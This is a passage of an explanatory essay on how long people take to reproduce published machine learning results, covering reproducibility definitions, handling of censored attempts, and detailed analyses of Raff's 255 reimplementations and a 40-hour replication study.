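# How long it takes people to reproduce published machine learning results

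## What counts as reproducing a result, and what counts as time

Machine learning researchers write programs that learn a task from examples. They publish their results in papers, which describe the method, give tables of measurements and sometimes include the code and data. A reproduction is an attempt by people other than the authors to obtain the results that a paper reports. Scientists usually attempt one to check whether a result holds up. Reproductions also bear on the more practical question of how long people would need to rebuild an AI model's training method from documents, and how often they would fail. An organisation would face this question if it had lost the training code, or still had the code but no staff who understood it, and had no AI system to help. People would then have to work from whatever documents remained.

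Such a rebuild is a reconstitution, meaning human work that restores a technical capability people have lost or no longer understand. Most of the evidence about how long it takes comes from studies with other aims. Researchers have timed reproductions to judge papers, to train students or to set a human baseline for AI systems. A figure like "40 hours per paper" from one of these studies is hard to use unless we know what the people had to start from, what they had to achieve, and which of their hours were counted.

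### What the rebuilders start from

In a rerun, people run the authors' code on the authors' data. In a reimplementation, they write new code from the paper's description. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, call these dependent and independent reproducibility. People rerunning code spend their time installing software, finding the data and getting suitable hardware. Reimplementing a method requires understanding it well enough to code it, then guessing whatever the authors left out.

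Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, sorts reproductions into four types by the documentation that the second team has to work from.

| Type | What survives | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Paper only | Code and data |
| R2 | Paper and code | Data |
| R3 | Paper and data | Code |
| R4 | Paper, code and data | A working software environment and hardware |

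R4 corresponds to a rerun, R1 and R3 to a reimplementation, and R2 lies in between. Real attempts don't always fit these categories neatly. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers. They classed a paper as R4 if its authors had published code for at least one of its experiments, so their R4 attempts could still involve writing a good deal of new code. They did not attempt papers whose data were closed, because collecting the data again was practically impossible for them. Their timings therefore don't measure how much longer a reproduction takes without the original data.

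How useful a paper alone is for reproducing a result depends on how fully it describes the method. Gundersen argues that prose is a poor substitute for code because it is imprecise and because journals and conferences limit its length. He cites a team that tried to reproduce the board-game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found that the AlphaGo paper lacked several details they needed. He also cites Henderson and colleagues, who got significantly different results from different implementations of the same algorithm, so a reimplementation can follow a paper faithfully and still not match its results.

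A rerun should be easier, but it is seldom simple, and it is possible only if the code is public. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined accepted papers at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share with public code fell at all five in 2025. Some authors release a trained model and the code to run it, but not the training code that a reconstitution needs. Hicsonmez and colleagues also describe released code that differs from the paper or omits processing steps that raised the published scores.

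Even complete code usually depends on particular versions of other people's software libraries. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, searched 1,008 code repositories linked from papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and reported that 39.2% had either of the two standard files for listing such libraries. Some authors use another kind of file, so the share that list their libraries may be higher. Without a list, whoever reruns the code has to find out by trial and error which versions work together.

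Gundersen sees little scientific value in having someone else run the same program on the same hardware. He considers a successful reproduction from sparse documentation more informative, because the result then doesn't depend on one piece of code or one dataset. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes the same trade-off, with R1 strongest on generality and weakest on reproducibility. But for people who only need to recover the training method, the best outcome is a rerun that works, and missing documentation only makes that harder.

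Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found that some writers use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably. Others use "reproduce" for getting the same results from the same data and methods, and "replicate" for confirming the findings in a new study. A third group reverses these two meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its own definitions of the two terms in 2020 with *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* now uses "reproducibility" to mean that an independent group gets the result with the authors' own materials, and "replicability" to mean that the group gets it with materials it made itself.

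Even the R-numbers have had conflicting meanings. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) describes an earlier three-level scheme in which R1 stood for the fullest documentation, the reverse of Gundersen's later usage. It is best to ignore the label and check what the second team had to work with.

### When an attempt counts as a success

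Gundersen defines three degrees to which an experiment can be reproduced. He calls the experiment's raw output its outcome, such as the label a program gives to each test image. Researchers compute an analysis from the outcome, such as an error rate, and then draw a conclusion, which he calls the interpretation. An experiment is outcome reproducible if a second team gets the same raw output, analysis reproducible if the output differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and interpretation reproducible if only the conclusion is the same.

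Identical output is a hard test for methods that start training from random numbers, because even the original researchers may get a different result when they repeat the training. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and colleagues (2020), who trained LeNet5, a neural network, 16 times with the same settings but different random starting values. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%.

Other researchers count claims or give partial credit. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) accepted a paper as reproducible if code Raff had written himself confirmed at least 75% of its claims. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test in which AI systems and people rebuild papers from scratch, gives each submission a replication score instead of a verdict. The score is the weighted share of a long list of requirements that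 the submission meets.

Suppose a paper proposes a new training method and compares its accuracy with that of an old method on four image collections, which makes four experiments. Another team reimplements both methods. Training on the first collection involves no random numbers, so a faithful reimplementation gives every image the same label as the original did.

| Experiment | Paper: new / old method | Reproduction: new / old method | Agreement |
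|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% / 90.0% | 92.0% / 90.0% | Identical output |
| 2 | 85.0% / 82.0% | 84.1% / 81.7% | Same conclusion |
| 3 | 78.0% / 74.0% | 77.2% / 74.5% | Same conclusion |
| 4 | 70.0% / 69.0% | 68.5% / 69.2% | Opposite conclusion |

If success means identical output in every experiment, the team has failed, because only one of the four matched. If it means the same conclusion in every experiment, the team has still failed, because of experiment 4. The team just meets Raff's criterion, with three claims out of four. Gundersen and colleagues mark each experiment as identical, consistent or failed, and would call this mixture a Partial Success, as they would if only one of the four had come out right. Whether the paper's overall conclusion stands depends on its wording, since experiment 4 contradicts "always more accurate" but is compatible with "usually more accurate".

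A partial score depends on the weights. If the four experiments count equally, and the credit for each is split equally between correct code, running it and a matching result, the team loses only the last third of experiment 4 and scores 11/12, or about 92%. If whoever sets the weights considers experiment 4 the most important and gives it half the total, the same work scores 5/6, or about 83%.

The definition of reproduction also determines when timing stops. Suppose the team reproduced the first three experiments in 25 hours, then spent another 60 on the fourth without getting it to agree. Under the 75% criterion, this is a success that took 25 hours, but under the stricter rule that every conclusion must match, it is a failure after 85 hours.

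### Three clocks

Active hours are the hours a person spends working on the task. Calendar time is the number of days from start to finish, including idle days. Machine time is the number of hours experiments run, whether or not anyone is watching.

A researcher who reimplements a paper alongside another job might work on it for 30 hours over ten weeks, with training runs, mostly overnight, that total 200 hours. She could truthfully report 30 hours, 70 days, or, if she adds unattended runs to her own work, up to 230 hours.

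Active hours measure how much labour a rebuild takes, but not how many days will pass before it is finished. Someone working on the paper full-time could get through the 30 hours in about four days, but the 200 hours of training take more than eight days on one machine if the runs follow one another. Four machines would cut that to about two days if the runs were independent. During debugging they often aren't, because the researcher has to see the result of one run before deciding what to change in the next, and adding staff doesn't shorten that wait.

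Published timings use all three measures of time, and some combine them. Gundersen and colleagues stopped each attempt at 40 hours of focused work, excluding breaks, which is close to active hours. Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, had only the dates on which he started and finished each paper, so his durations are calendar time and include periods when he was busy with something else. Starace and colleagues had people work part-time within a four-week window and counted hours when experiments ran unattended, so their totals may be much higher than the hours people spent working.

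### Attempts that end without a result

Many studies set a time cap, a limit fixed in advance at which people stop even if they haven't reproduced the result. Someone who stops at 40 hours without success would have needed more than 40. Statisticians call such an attempt censored because it gives only a lower bound on the time needed. Attempts that people give up on before the cap are also censored.

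Leaving out unfinished attempts and averaging the rest underestimates how long a reproduction takes, because a time cap excludes the slowest attempts. Suppose that five people try the same reimplementation under a cap of 40 hours. Three finish, after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and two are still working when time runs out. The average of the successes is 20 hours. If the other two would have finished after 60 and 140 hours, the true average is 52. Counting them as 40 hours each gives 28, which is closer but still too low because both needed more than 40. The median is a better measure here because it is 30 hours however long the last two would have taken.

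When people give up at different moments, a little more arithmetic is necessary. Medical statisticians have a method for it, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which they use for patients who leave a trial alive. Each attempt counts as open until it ends. At every success one works out what fraction of the open attempts is still open afterwards, and multiplies the fractions together. Change the example so that one of the two unsuccessful people quits at 15 hours:

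- At 10 hours, one of five open attempts succeeds, which leaves 4/5.
- At 20 hours, three attempts are open and one succeeds: 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or 53%.
- At 30 hours, two are open and one succeeds: 8/15 × 1/2 = 4/15, or 27%.

An estimated 27% of such attempts would still be unfinished after 30 hours. This assumes that the person who quit at 15 hours was as likely to finish as those who carried on. People tend to abandon work that is going badly, and when they do, the estimate is too low.

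Research that compares people with AI systems nonetheless often times only the successful attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses the geometric mean over successful human attempts as the human time for a task. *Think Fast* (2026) bases its times on the 495 correct attempts out of 733 that people made at benchmark problems. Such times may be good enough for ranking tasks by difficulty, but they will tend to underestimate how long a person needs when they have to keep working until they succeed. The underestimate will tend to be larger on harder tasks, where more attempts fail.

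A lower bound also doesn't show whether a reproduction is slow or impossible. Raff treats each paper as a patient who "survives" until somebody reproduces it, and compares a paper that can't be reproduced to a patient who lives forever. If even a few papers are like that, the average time over all papers is infinite. Researchers can still estimate the share of papers that people reproduce within a given number of hours.

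## One researcher's record of 255 reimplementations

Raff was not planning a study of reproduction when he began writing JSAT, a Java library of machine learning methods that he built by implementing published methods one after another. He kept notes from the beginning because, on an earlier project, fixing old bugs had forced him to find the papers behind his code and work through them again. He also implemented so many methods because he had avoided most advanced mathematics courses as a student, and coding a method was the fastest way for him to understand it. By 2019 the notes covered enough attempts for a statistical study.

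He included papers that proposed at least one new method and that he first tried to implement between January 2012 and December 2017. He excluded papers if he had looked at the authors' code before succeeding, as well as papers by close friends, colleagues and academic advisers. That left 255 papers, dating from 1984 to 2017. He tried to reimplement each one using standard software libraries, starting them all before AI systems could write much usable code.

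Raff reproduced 162 of the 255 papers (63.5%) and failed with the other 93. His 75% criterion was fairly generous about what counted as confirming a claim. For a reported 700-fold speedup, he accepted a 300-fold one because it was of the same order of magnitude. If a paper reported that its method beat the alternatives on most tasks, his version had to win at least 90% as often. His example gives the threshold for a 95% win rate as 81%, but 90% of 95% is 85.5%. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, and he judged generated images by eye.

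### Which papers he could reproduce

For each paper, Raff recorded 26 features, such as the number of equations per page and the hardware needed, and tested each separately for a link with success. He found a link for ten. The table gives his counts for six of those ten.

| Feature | Group | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readability (times he had to read the paper) | Excellent (1) | 45 of 45 (100%) |
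| | Good (2–3) | 70 of 78 (90%) |
| | Ok (4–5) | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | Low (6 or more) | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Algorithm difficulty (lines of code) | Low (up to 500) | 82 of 103 (80%) |
| | Medium (500–1,500) | 50 of 88 (57%) |
| | High (over 1,500) | 30 of 64 (47%) |
| Pseudocode | None | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| | Terse steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| | Fairly complete | 67 of 102 (66%) |
| | Close to real code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
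| Hyperparameters specified | Yes | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| | Partly | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| | No | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Emphasis | Experiments | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| | Balanced | 65 of 91 (71%) |
| | Theory | 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Hardware needed | Desktop computer | 135 of 213 (63%) |
| | Consumer graphics card | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| | Server | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| | Cluster | 0 of 10 (0%) |

Readability has by far the strongest link with success. Raff measured it by counting how many times he had to read a paper before he felt that he had implemented the whole method and had only bugs left to find, not by judging the prose. The count therefore depends partly on how hard the attempt was, since someone who struggles with a method rereads the paper more often even if it is well written. Because the count is known only after an attempt, it is not much use for predicting which unread papers will be hard to reimplement.

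Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how large a step the program takes when it corrects an error. Papers that specified them, or described how the authors had searched for them, did nearly twice as well as papers that didn't. Anyone writing up a method can act on this finding by including those details.

Papers without pseudocode (an outline of a program in a mixture of code and ordinary language) did better than papers whose pseudocode was a terse list of steps. Raff's explanation is that readers of a terse list have to go back and forth between sections, while authors who leave out pseudocode have to explain the procedure properly in the text.

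He failed to reproduce any of the ten papers that needed a cluster, meaning many computers working together, although he had access to one. He suggests that software for spreading work across machines was immature, or that papers leave out details of how the cluster was set up, but he had no data to tell which. Ten papers is a small sample, and someone with a one-in-four chance of reproducing each would still fail at all ten about 6% of the time. Still, the biggest AI models need clusters to train, so this is probably the most worrying result in the table for reconstitution.

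Released code and public data made no clear difference to whether he could reproduce a paper. He reproduced 68% of papers whose authors had released code and 59% of the rest, but that gap could be due to chance. He reproduced 65% of papers that used at least one public dataset and 59% of those that used none. Neither the year of publication nor the year he first tried the paper had a detectable effect, so there is no sign that he improved with practice.

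His success rate varied with the subject of the paper. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but none of the six on Bayesian methods or the four on fairness. He warns against generalising from this, since he was not an expert in every field. He also tested each feature of the papers separately, so the results don't separate causes that occur together. For example, deep learning papers tend to need a graphics card, and he had high success rates both with deep learning papers and with papers that needed a graphics card.

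Raff did not record why each failure happened. From memory, he lists ambiguous notation, missing steps, small unstated settings that mattered a great deal, and equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself, with different results. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. If he is right, most of the 93 failures came from poor documentation or gaps in his own expertise, and someone else might have succeeded.

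### What the 84% after contact with authors refers to

When he was stuck, Raff sometimes emailed the authors. He asked about 50 papers and got replies about 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26 (84.6%) and one of the 24 whose authors never answered.

Gundersen and colleagues describe this as an increase in reproducibility from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted the authors. The original paper reports no such increase. The 84% is the success rate for the 26 papers whose authors replied, while 63.5% is the rate for all 255 papers, including those 26. He reproduced 23 of the 50 papers he asked about (46%), compared with 68% of the other 205, as one would expect if he mostly asked about papers he was struggling to reproduce.

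Help from authors can't have raised the overall rate by much. If all 22 successes that involved a reply depended on it, he would have reproduced 140 papers without help, or 55%. If none depended on it, he would have reproduced all 162 anyway. The rate for someone working from documents alone therefore lies between 55% and 63.5%, assuming no reply made matters worse.

For the difficult papers the difference could be much larger. Raff points out that a reply may have motivated him to keep going, and authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers, so the gap between 22 of 26 and 1 of 24 may not be due to the replies alone. But people rebuilding a lost system might well find that its authors have left or can't be reached. The closest match in Raff's record is the 24 papers for which his questions went unanswered, of which he reproduced one.

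### Dates for 90 of the successes

The only duration Raff gave in the 2019 paper was his longest, 4.5 years of on-and-off work before he reproduced the results. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, asked how long the other implementations had taken. The question led to *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at the AAAI conference in 2021. In its acknowledgements, Raff thanks the reviewer and admits he had badly underestimated the work involved.

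He took the start date of each implementation from Mendeley, the program in which he organised his papers, and the finish date from GitHub, where he stored JSAT's code. Both dates survived for 90 of the 162 successes. The mean time from start to finish was 218.8 days and the median 53.5 days. The mean is about four times the median because he finished most papers fairly quickly, while some took him months or years.

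These figures are in calendar time, and Raff kept interrupting the work, so they can't be converted into hours. Ninety papers at an average of 218.8 days come to 19,692 days, or about 54 years. Raff says the data took eight years to accumulate, so on average he must have had nearly seven of these papers in progress at once, in addition to the failed attempts and the successes without dates.

The median also excludes the failures. Half of the dated successes took 53.5 days or less. If the undated successes were just as quick, Raff reproduced about 81 of the 255 papers (32%, not half) within 53.5 days of starting.

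### The Cox model

To find out which features went with quick reproduction, Raff used a Cox model, a standard tool in medical research for comparing how soon patients recover or die. The model describes a hazard, which here is the momentary rate of success: how fast he was completing papers at a given age, among those of that age still open. It has the formula

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

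Each x is a feature of the paper. For a yes-or-no feature, such as excellent readability, x is 1 if the paper has it and 0 if it doesn't. The researcher estimates each coefficient β from the data. The baseline hazard, λ₀(t), is the rate of success after t days for a paper whose features are all zero. It can vary with time in any way.

The model assumes that a feature multiplies the baseline hazard by the same factor at all times. This factor, exp(β), is the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 2 means that on any given day, an open paper with the feature is twice as likely to be finished as an otherwise similar open paper without it.

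The estimation goes through the successes in order of duration. For each one, it calculates the probability that this paper, out of all those still open at that age, would be the next to succeed. That probability is the paper's own factor divided by the sum of the factors of all the open papers. If three papers are open, one with a factor of 4.46 and two with a factor of 1, the chance that the first will succeed next is 4.46/6.46, or 69%. The baseline hazard multiplies every term in the fraction and cancels out, so the calculation doesn't require it. A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the observed order of successes most probable.

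The coefficients therefore depend only on how the papers rank by reproduction time. They would be the same if every paper had taken Raff ten times as long.

A censored attempt stays in the sum only while it is open. Raff had no record of when he gave up on his 93 failures. He assumed that he had probably spent longer on the papers he failed to reproduce than on the ones he reproduced, and assigned all 93 failures the mean duration of the successes, 218.8 days. Every failure is therefore included in the sum for each success that took less than 218.8 days, and in none of the sums for longer ones. He also left out the 72 successes without dates, which raises the share of failures from 36% (93 of 255 papers) to 51% (93 of 183) in the survival analysis.

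Raff tested whether each feature multiplies the hazard by a constant factor. Only two failed, the number of equations per page and the year of the first attempt. With 34 coefficients, he would have expected one or two to fail by chance.

He then measured how well the model predicts the order in which papers succeed. His measure was the concordance, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. His model scored 0.73 on papers he had held back from the fitting. That is a respectable score, but it depends a good deal on telling successes from failures. At least 45 of the dated successes took less than 218.8 days, and each forms a pair with all 93 failures, which makes at least 4,185 pairs. The 90 successes form only 4,005 pairs among themselves. So more than half of the usable pairs compare a paper he reproduced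 with one he didn't, and a model could order many of those correctly without predicting speed.

### Readability, pseudocode and difficulty

The table shows Raff's estimates for the three features that matter most here. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for each hazard ratio, calculated by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the coefficient and converting the two endpoints to hazard ratios.

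| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | Hazard ratio | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability: excellent | 1.49 | 0.37 | 4.46 | 2.1–9.2 |
| Readability: good | 0.99 | 0.22 | 2.70 | 1.7–4.1 |
| Readability: ok | −0.17 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Readability: low | −1.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Pseudocode: none | 0.68 | 0.21 | 1.97 | 1.3–3.0 |
| Pseudocode: terse steps | −0.65 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.3–1.0 |
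| Pseudocode: fairly complete | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Pseudocode: close to real code | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.4–2.3 |
| Difficulty: low | 0.44 | 0.23 | 1.56 | 1.0–2.4 |
| Difficulty: medium | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Difficulty: high | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.6–1.5 |

The ranges are also rough because Raff had to add a penalty when fitting the model. Some combination of features separated the data perfectly, so the coefficients would otherwise have grown without limit. He warns that the usual significance tests are not strictly accurate with this penalty.

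The hazard ratio of 4.46 for excellent papers is relative to a hypothetical paper in none of the four readability groups, because each group has its own coefficient. Two groups can be compared by dividing their hazard ratios. The rate of success for papers with excellent readability is about 1.7 times that for papers with good readability and about 16 times that for papers with low readability.

The effect of difficulty is less consistent. Methods that took up to 500 lines of code have the highest rate, but methods of over 1,500 lines have a higher rate than those in between. The standard errors are large enough that this could be chance. Long programs may also be slow to write mainly when the paper is hard to follow, which the readability coefficients already capture. Either way, these data don't support a rule that twice the code takes twice the time.

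Raff also fitted a more flexible model built from decision trees, which raised the concordance to 0.80. In that model, longer papers took less time to reproduce, up to about 35 pages, and reproduction times had been rising since 2005. Papers whose authors had released their code also took less time, although he had never looked at the code. He suspects that knowing the code existed made him more confident that the result was real, so he put in more effort. People attempting a reconstitution would have the same encouragement, since they would know the system had once worked.

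### Does 4.46 mean 4.46 times as fast?

Raff interprets the hazard ratios as ratios of time. By his reading, excellent readability cut the time to reproduce a paper by a factor of 4.46, good readability cut it by a factor of 2.70, and low readability multiplied it by 3.70 (1/0.27). But a hazard ratio is a ratio of rates, and converting it into a ratio of times requires the baseline hazard, which the Cox model does not specify.

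Medical statisticians warn about the same mistake. *Treatment effect measures for culture conversion endpoints*, on trials of tuberculosis drugs, explains that a hazard ratio above 1 implies a faster recovery but does not measure how much time the patient saves. According to *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis*, dividing a median time by the hazard ratio requires assuming that the times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that the hazard is constant.

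The rate of success seems to have fallen over time, with many papers reproduced in the first weeks and the rest tending to take much longer. The mean of Raff's 90 durations is 4.1 times their median, whereas a constant hazard would give an exponential distribution, whose mean is only 1.44 times its median. Raff's reading would be right if the hazard were constant, since a paper with 4.46 times the chance of success every day would then take 1/4.46 of the time on average. When the rate falls, a slower paper is delayed by more than its hazard ratio would imply, because the rate has dropped by the time the paper would have been finished at the original rate.

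The Weibull distribution, a common choice in survival analysis, makes it possible to work out how much more. In this distribution the share of papers still open after t days is

S(t) = exp(−(t/a)ᵏ)

where a sets the time scale and k, the shape, determines whether the hazard rises (k above 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or falls (k below 1). A hazard ratio h multiplies the term (t/a)ᵏ. Half the papers are finished when h × (t/a)ᵏ equals ln 2, or about 0.69, so the median time is a × (0.69/h)^(1/k). Compared with a paper for which h is 1, the median is shorter by a factor of h^(1/k). The conversion in *Smooth transformation models for survival analysis* is equivalent: divide the logarithm of the hazard ratio by the shape.

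| Shape k | Rate of success over time | Mean ÷ median | Cut in time for a hazard ratio of 4.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises | 1.06 | 2.1-fold |
| 1 | Constant | 1.44 | 4.46-fold |
| 0.75 | Falls slowly | 1.94 | 7.3-fold |
| 0.5 | Falls quickly | 4.16 | 20-fold |

Raff's mean-to-median ratio of 4.1 suggests a Weibull shape close to 0.5. With that shape, a hazard ratio of 4.46 would shorten the median time by a factor of 4.46 squared, or about 20. If the slower paper had a median of 53.5 days, the faster one would have a median of 12 days under a constant hazard and less than 3 days under the Weibull distribution.

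The factor of 20 illustrates how much the conversion can matter, but it is not a reliable estimate, because its shape comes from all the dated successes together and ignores the failures. A mixture of easy and hard papers can also produce a falling rate, even if the rate for each paper is constant, because the easy ones are finished first. In that case the true factor could be much nearer to 4.46. Applying the shape of 0.5 to the comparison between excellent and low readability also turns the hazard ratio of 16 into a 260-fold difference in time, which is hard to believe.

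The Cox coefficients reflect both whether Raff reproduced a paper and how long it took, because the model includes the failures as papers that were still open. Raff argues that the Cox results concern only the time taken, and that his 2019 results concern whether he could reproduce a paper. But he reproduced all of the excellent papers and failed on 61 of the 75 low ones, so the low group would have a small hazard ratio even if the few papers in it that he did reproduce had gone as quickly as the rest. The hazard ratios are good evidence that papers he could implement after one reading tended to succeed sooner and more often, but they can't be used to estimate days saved.

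### How far the record extends to other people and papers

Raff acknowledges that assigning 218.8 days to all 93 failures is a guess. He may have dropped some papers within a week and pursued others for years. To see how much the guess matters, he repeated the analysis with the median, 53.5 days. Readability, pseudocode and a paper's emphasis on theory or experiments stayed strongly significant. The p-value for algorithm difficulty (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if difficulty had no effect) rose from 0.03 to 0.07. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, although Raff reports in the appendix that the same results remained significant. The concordance of the tree model fell from 0.80 to 0.76.

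Raff says he got similar results with a wide range of other values, so the finding about readability doesn't depend on that one number. However, every version assumes that all the failures lasted the same amount of time. It would be more realistic to assume that he gave up sooner on some kinds of paper than on others, but that would require records he didn't keep.

Raff made all 255 attempts himself, so which papers he tried and which ones he found easy depended on his training and interests. He also implemented many of them for the same library, so code and knowledge from one method could help with the next. Gundersen and colleagues think that 63.5% is probably an overestimate for this reason. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an article he wrote about the study, Raff gives the rate as 62% and calls it a lower bound, because specialists might succeed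 where he had failed. Both views could be right about different people, since a generalist who starts without related code or knowledge would probably do worse than Raff, and a specialist in the paper's field might do better.

His choice of papers is a bigger obstacle to applying the record to modern AI. He favoured nearest-neighbour methods, linear models and kernel methods, which are mostly older techniques that a single computer can handle. Some were so well known that he could learn them from lecture notes as well as from the original paper. Only 28 of the 255 papers were about deep learning, and 213 needed only a desktop computer costing up to $2,000. The durations may be even less representative, since all 90 come from JSAT, which is a Java library. Anything he wrote with PyTorch, a popular deep learning library for Python, would not have gone into it, so the 90 probably include few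 of his deep learning successes.

A better record of the same kind would take far more work. Raff calculates that 125 people working under the same conditions for eight years each would put in a thousand years of effort.

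## Replication teams working to a fixed limit of hours

Gundersen and colleagues set a limit of 40 working hours for each paper. A fixed limit gives a better measure of effort than Raff's dates, which don't show how many hours he worked, but it misses reproductions that would have succeeded with more time.

They started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They didn't attempt eight of the 30, including the AlphaGo paper, because they lacked the data or the hardware. They had the data for the other 22, and at least some of the authors' code for seven of those. They chose a 40-hour limit partly for practical reasons and partly because they expected a well-documented study to be reproducible in that time. Unlike Raff, they didn't write to any authors, so their results are closer to what people could do with documents alone.

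The team worked on one experiment at a time, usually starting with the first one in the paper that it had the materials for. It counted one method run on one dataset as one experiment, so a paper that compares four methods on five datasets contains 20. The 22 papers contained 345 experiments, with between one and 68 per paper.

The table shows half of the 22 papers. The experiment counts are converted from the percentages that Gundersen and colleagues published.

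| Paper | Available | Hours recorded | Experiments completed | In agreement | Why work stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues 2016b | Data | 22 | 1 of 1 | 1 | Finished | Success |
| Rodriguez and Laio 2014 | Code and data | 33 | 6 of 7 | 6 | Unclear text | Success |
| Chen, Lin and colleagues 2014 | Code and data | 8 | 6 of 16 | 6 | Missing code | Success |
| Saad and colleagues 2012 | Code and data | 25 | 1 of 10 | 1 | Missing code | Success |
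| Li, Niu and Xiao 2012 | Data | 40 | 46 of 46 | 34 | Finished | Partial Success |
| Akay and Karaboga 2012 | Data | 40 | 8 of 68 | 1 | Time | Partial Success |
| Peng and colleagues 2012 | Code and data | 10 | 24 of 31 | 0 | Missing code | Failure |
| Goferman and colleagues 2012 | Data | 40 | 2 of 2 | 0 | Finished | Failure |
| Donahue and colleagues 2014 | Data | 40 | 1 of 4 | 0 | Time | Failure |
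| Le and Mikolov 2014 | Data | 40 | 0 of 3 | – | Time | No Result |
| Jia and colleagues 2016a | Data | 8 | 0 of 10 | – | Unclear text | No Result |

The recorded hours for all 22 papers average about 32, and 14 of the entries are exactly 40. This average overstates the hours people worked, because the team gave up on some papers early and entered those attempts as 40 hours. It gave up when a paper needed more computing power than the team had or when no result could have arrived in the time left. The average is also lower than the time complete reproductions would take, because the team stopped work on 19 of the 22 papers with experiments unfinished.

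Only one of the eight entries below 40 hours is a completed reproduction. On the other seven, the team stopped because code was missing or the text was too unclear to follow. The team spent 8 hours on the second Jia paper before concluding that it didn't contain enough information.

### What counted as a success

Gundersen and colleagues report six Successes, five Partial Successes, six Failures and five papers with No Result, for which the team completed none of the experiments. They conclude that they at least partly reproduced 50% of these 22 papers. If the eight papers they never started count as failures, the figure is 11 of 30, or 37%.

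A paper counts as a Success if every experiment the team completed agreed with it, however few they completed. The paper by Saad and colleagues is a Success even though the team completed only one of its ten experiments. The six Successes contain 56 experiments, of which the team completed 20. Across all 22 papers, the team completed about 119 of the 345 experiments, and 61 of those agreed with the original. More than half of the 61 come from one paper, by Li, Niu and Xiao.

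Only one of the 22 papers had every experiment completed with matching results. It contained a single experiment, which took 22 hours. If only a full match counts as success, the other 21 attempts are censored, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 94% of such papers would still not be fully reproduced after 40 hours. One success is far too few to estimate a median time.

The outcome labels also differ between two versions of the study. In an earlier preprint, Gundersen and colleagues labelled only one paper a Success in the table, although they counted six in the text. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2025 has new labels for five papers, which match the totals in the text. One of the five, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, changed from Failure to Success. The hours and percentages for each paper stayed the same, so the corrections don't affect calculations based on them.

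Most reconstitutions wouldn't need a full match. Many of the experiments in a paper show that a new method beats older ones or that it works on additional datasets, and people who want to recover the method could stop once it worked on data they cared about. For them, the 50% is a more useful figure than the single complete reproduction, but it is still imperfect because the published table doesn't separate experiments on the new method from experiments on the older ones.

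### How much the authors' code helped

The team at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that had code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that had only data (33%). With samples this small, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The gap is larger for full Successes, at five of seven against one of 15, and would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

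The team still had to write any code that the authors hadn't released. One sentence in the paper says the team wrote the methods from scratch for papers with code, but this contradicts the rest of the description and is presumably a slip for "papers without code". In Raff's record, released code had no clear benefit, but he hadn't looked at that code before succeeding.

Part of the gap may come from differences between papers that have released code and those that don't. One of the seven describes XGBoost, which was written for other people to use, so its authors had reasons to make it easy to run. The scoring also favoured papers with code, because the team attempted only the experiments that the released method code covered. The harder experiments it didn't cover could not count against the paper.

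The 40-hour limit probably accounts for more of the gap. The team failed to reproduce ten papers without code, and it stopped on seven of them at least partly because of time. It had completed no experiments on three of the seven, and none of the experiments it completed on the other four (between one and five each) matched the published results. One matching experiment would have made any of these papers a Partial Success. If more time had produced one for all seven, the rate for papers without code would have been 12 of 15, or 80%, close to the 86% for papers with code. That is an upper bound, since some of the seven may have had errors or hardware needs that more time would not have fixed. The data don't show whether code makes otherwise impossible reproductions possible or mainly makes them faster.

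Other researchers have had much less success with open code. Gundersen and colleagues cite Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), who tried to reproduce eight language processing papers with code and data available and succeeded with two (25%). That sample and the six out of seven (86%) are both small, and the six include a paper for which half of the completed experiments failed. It would therefore be unwise to plan on an 86% chance of success whenever some code is available.

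### Problems that went with failure

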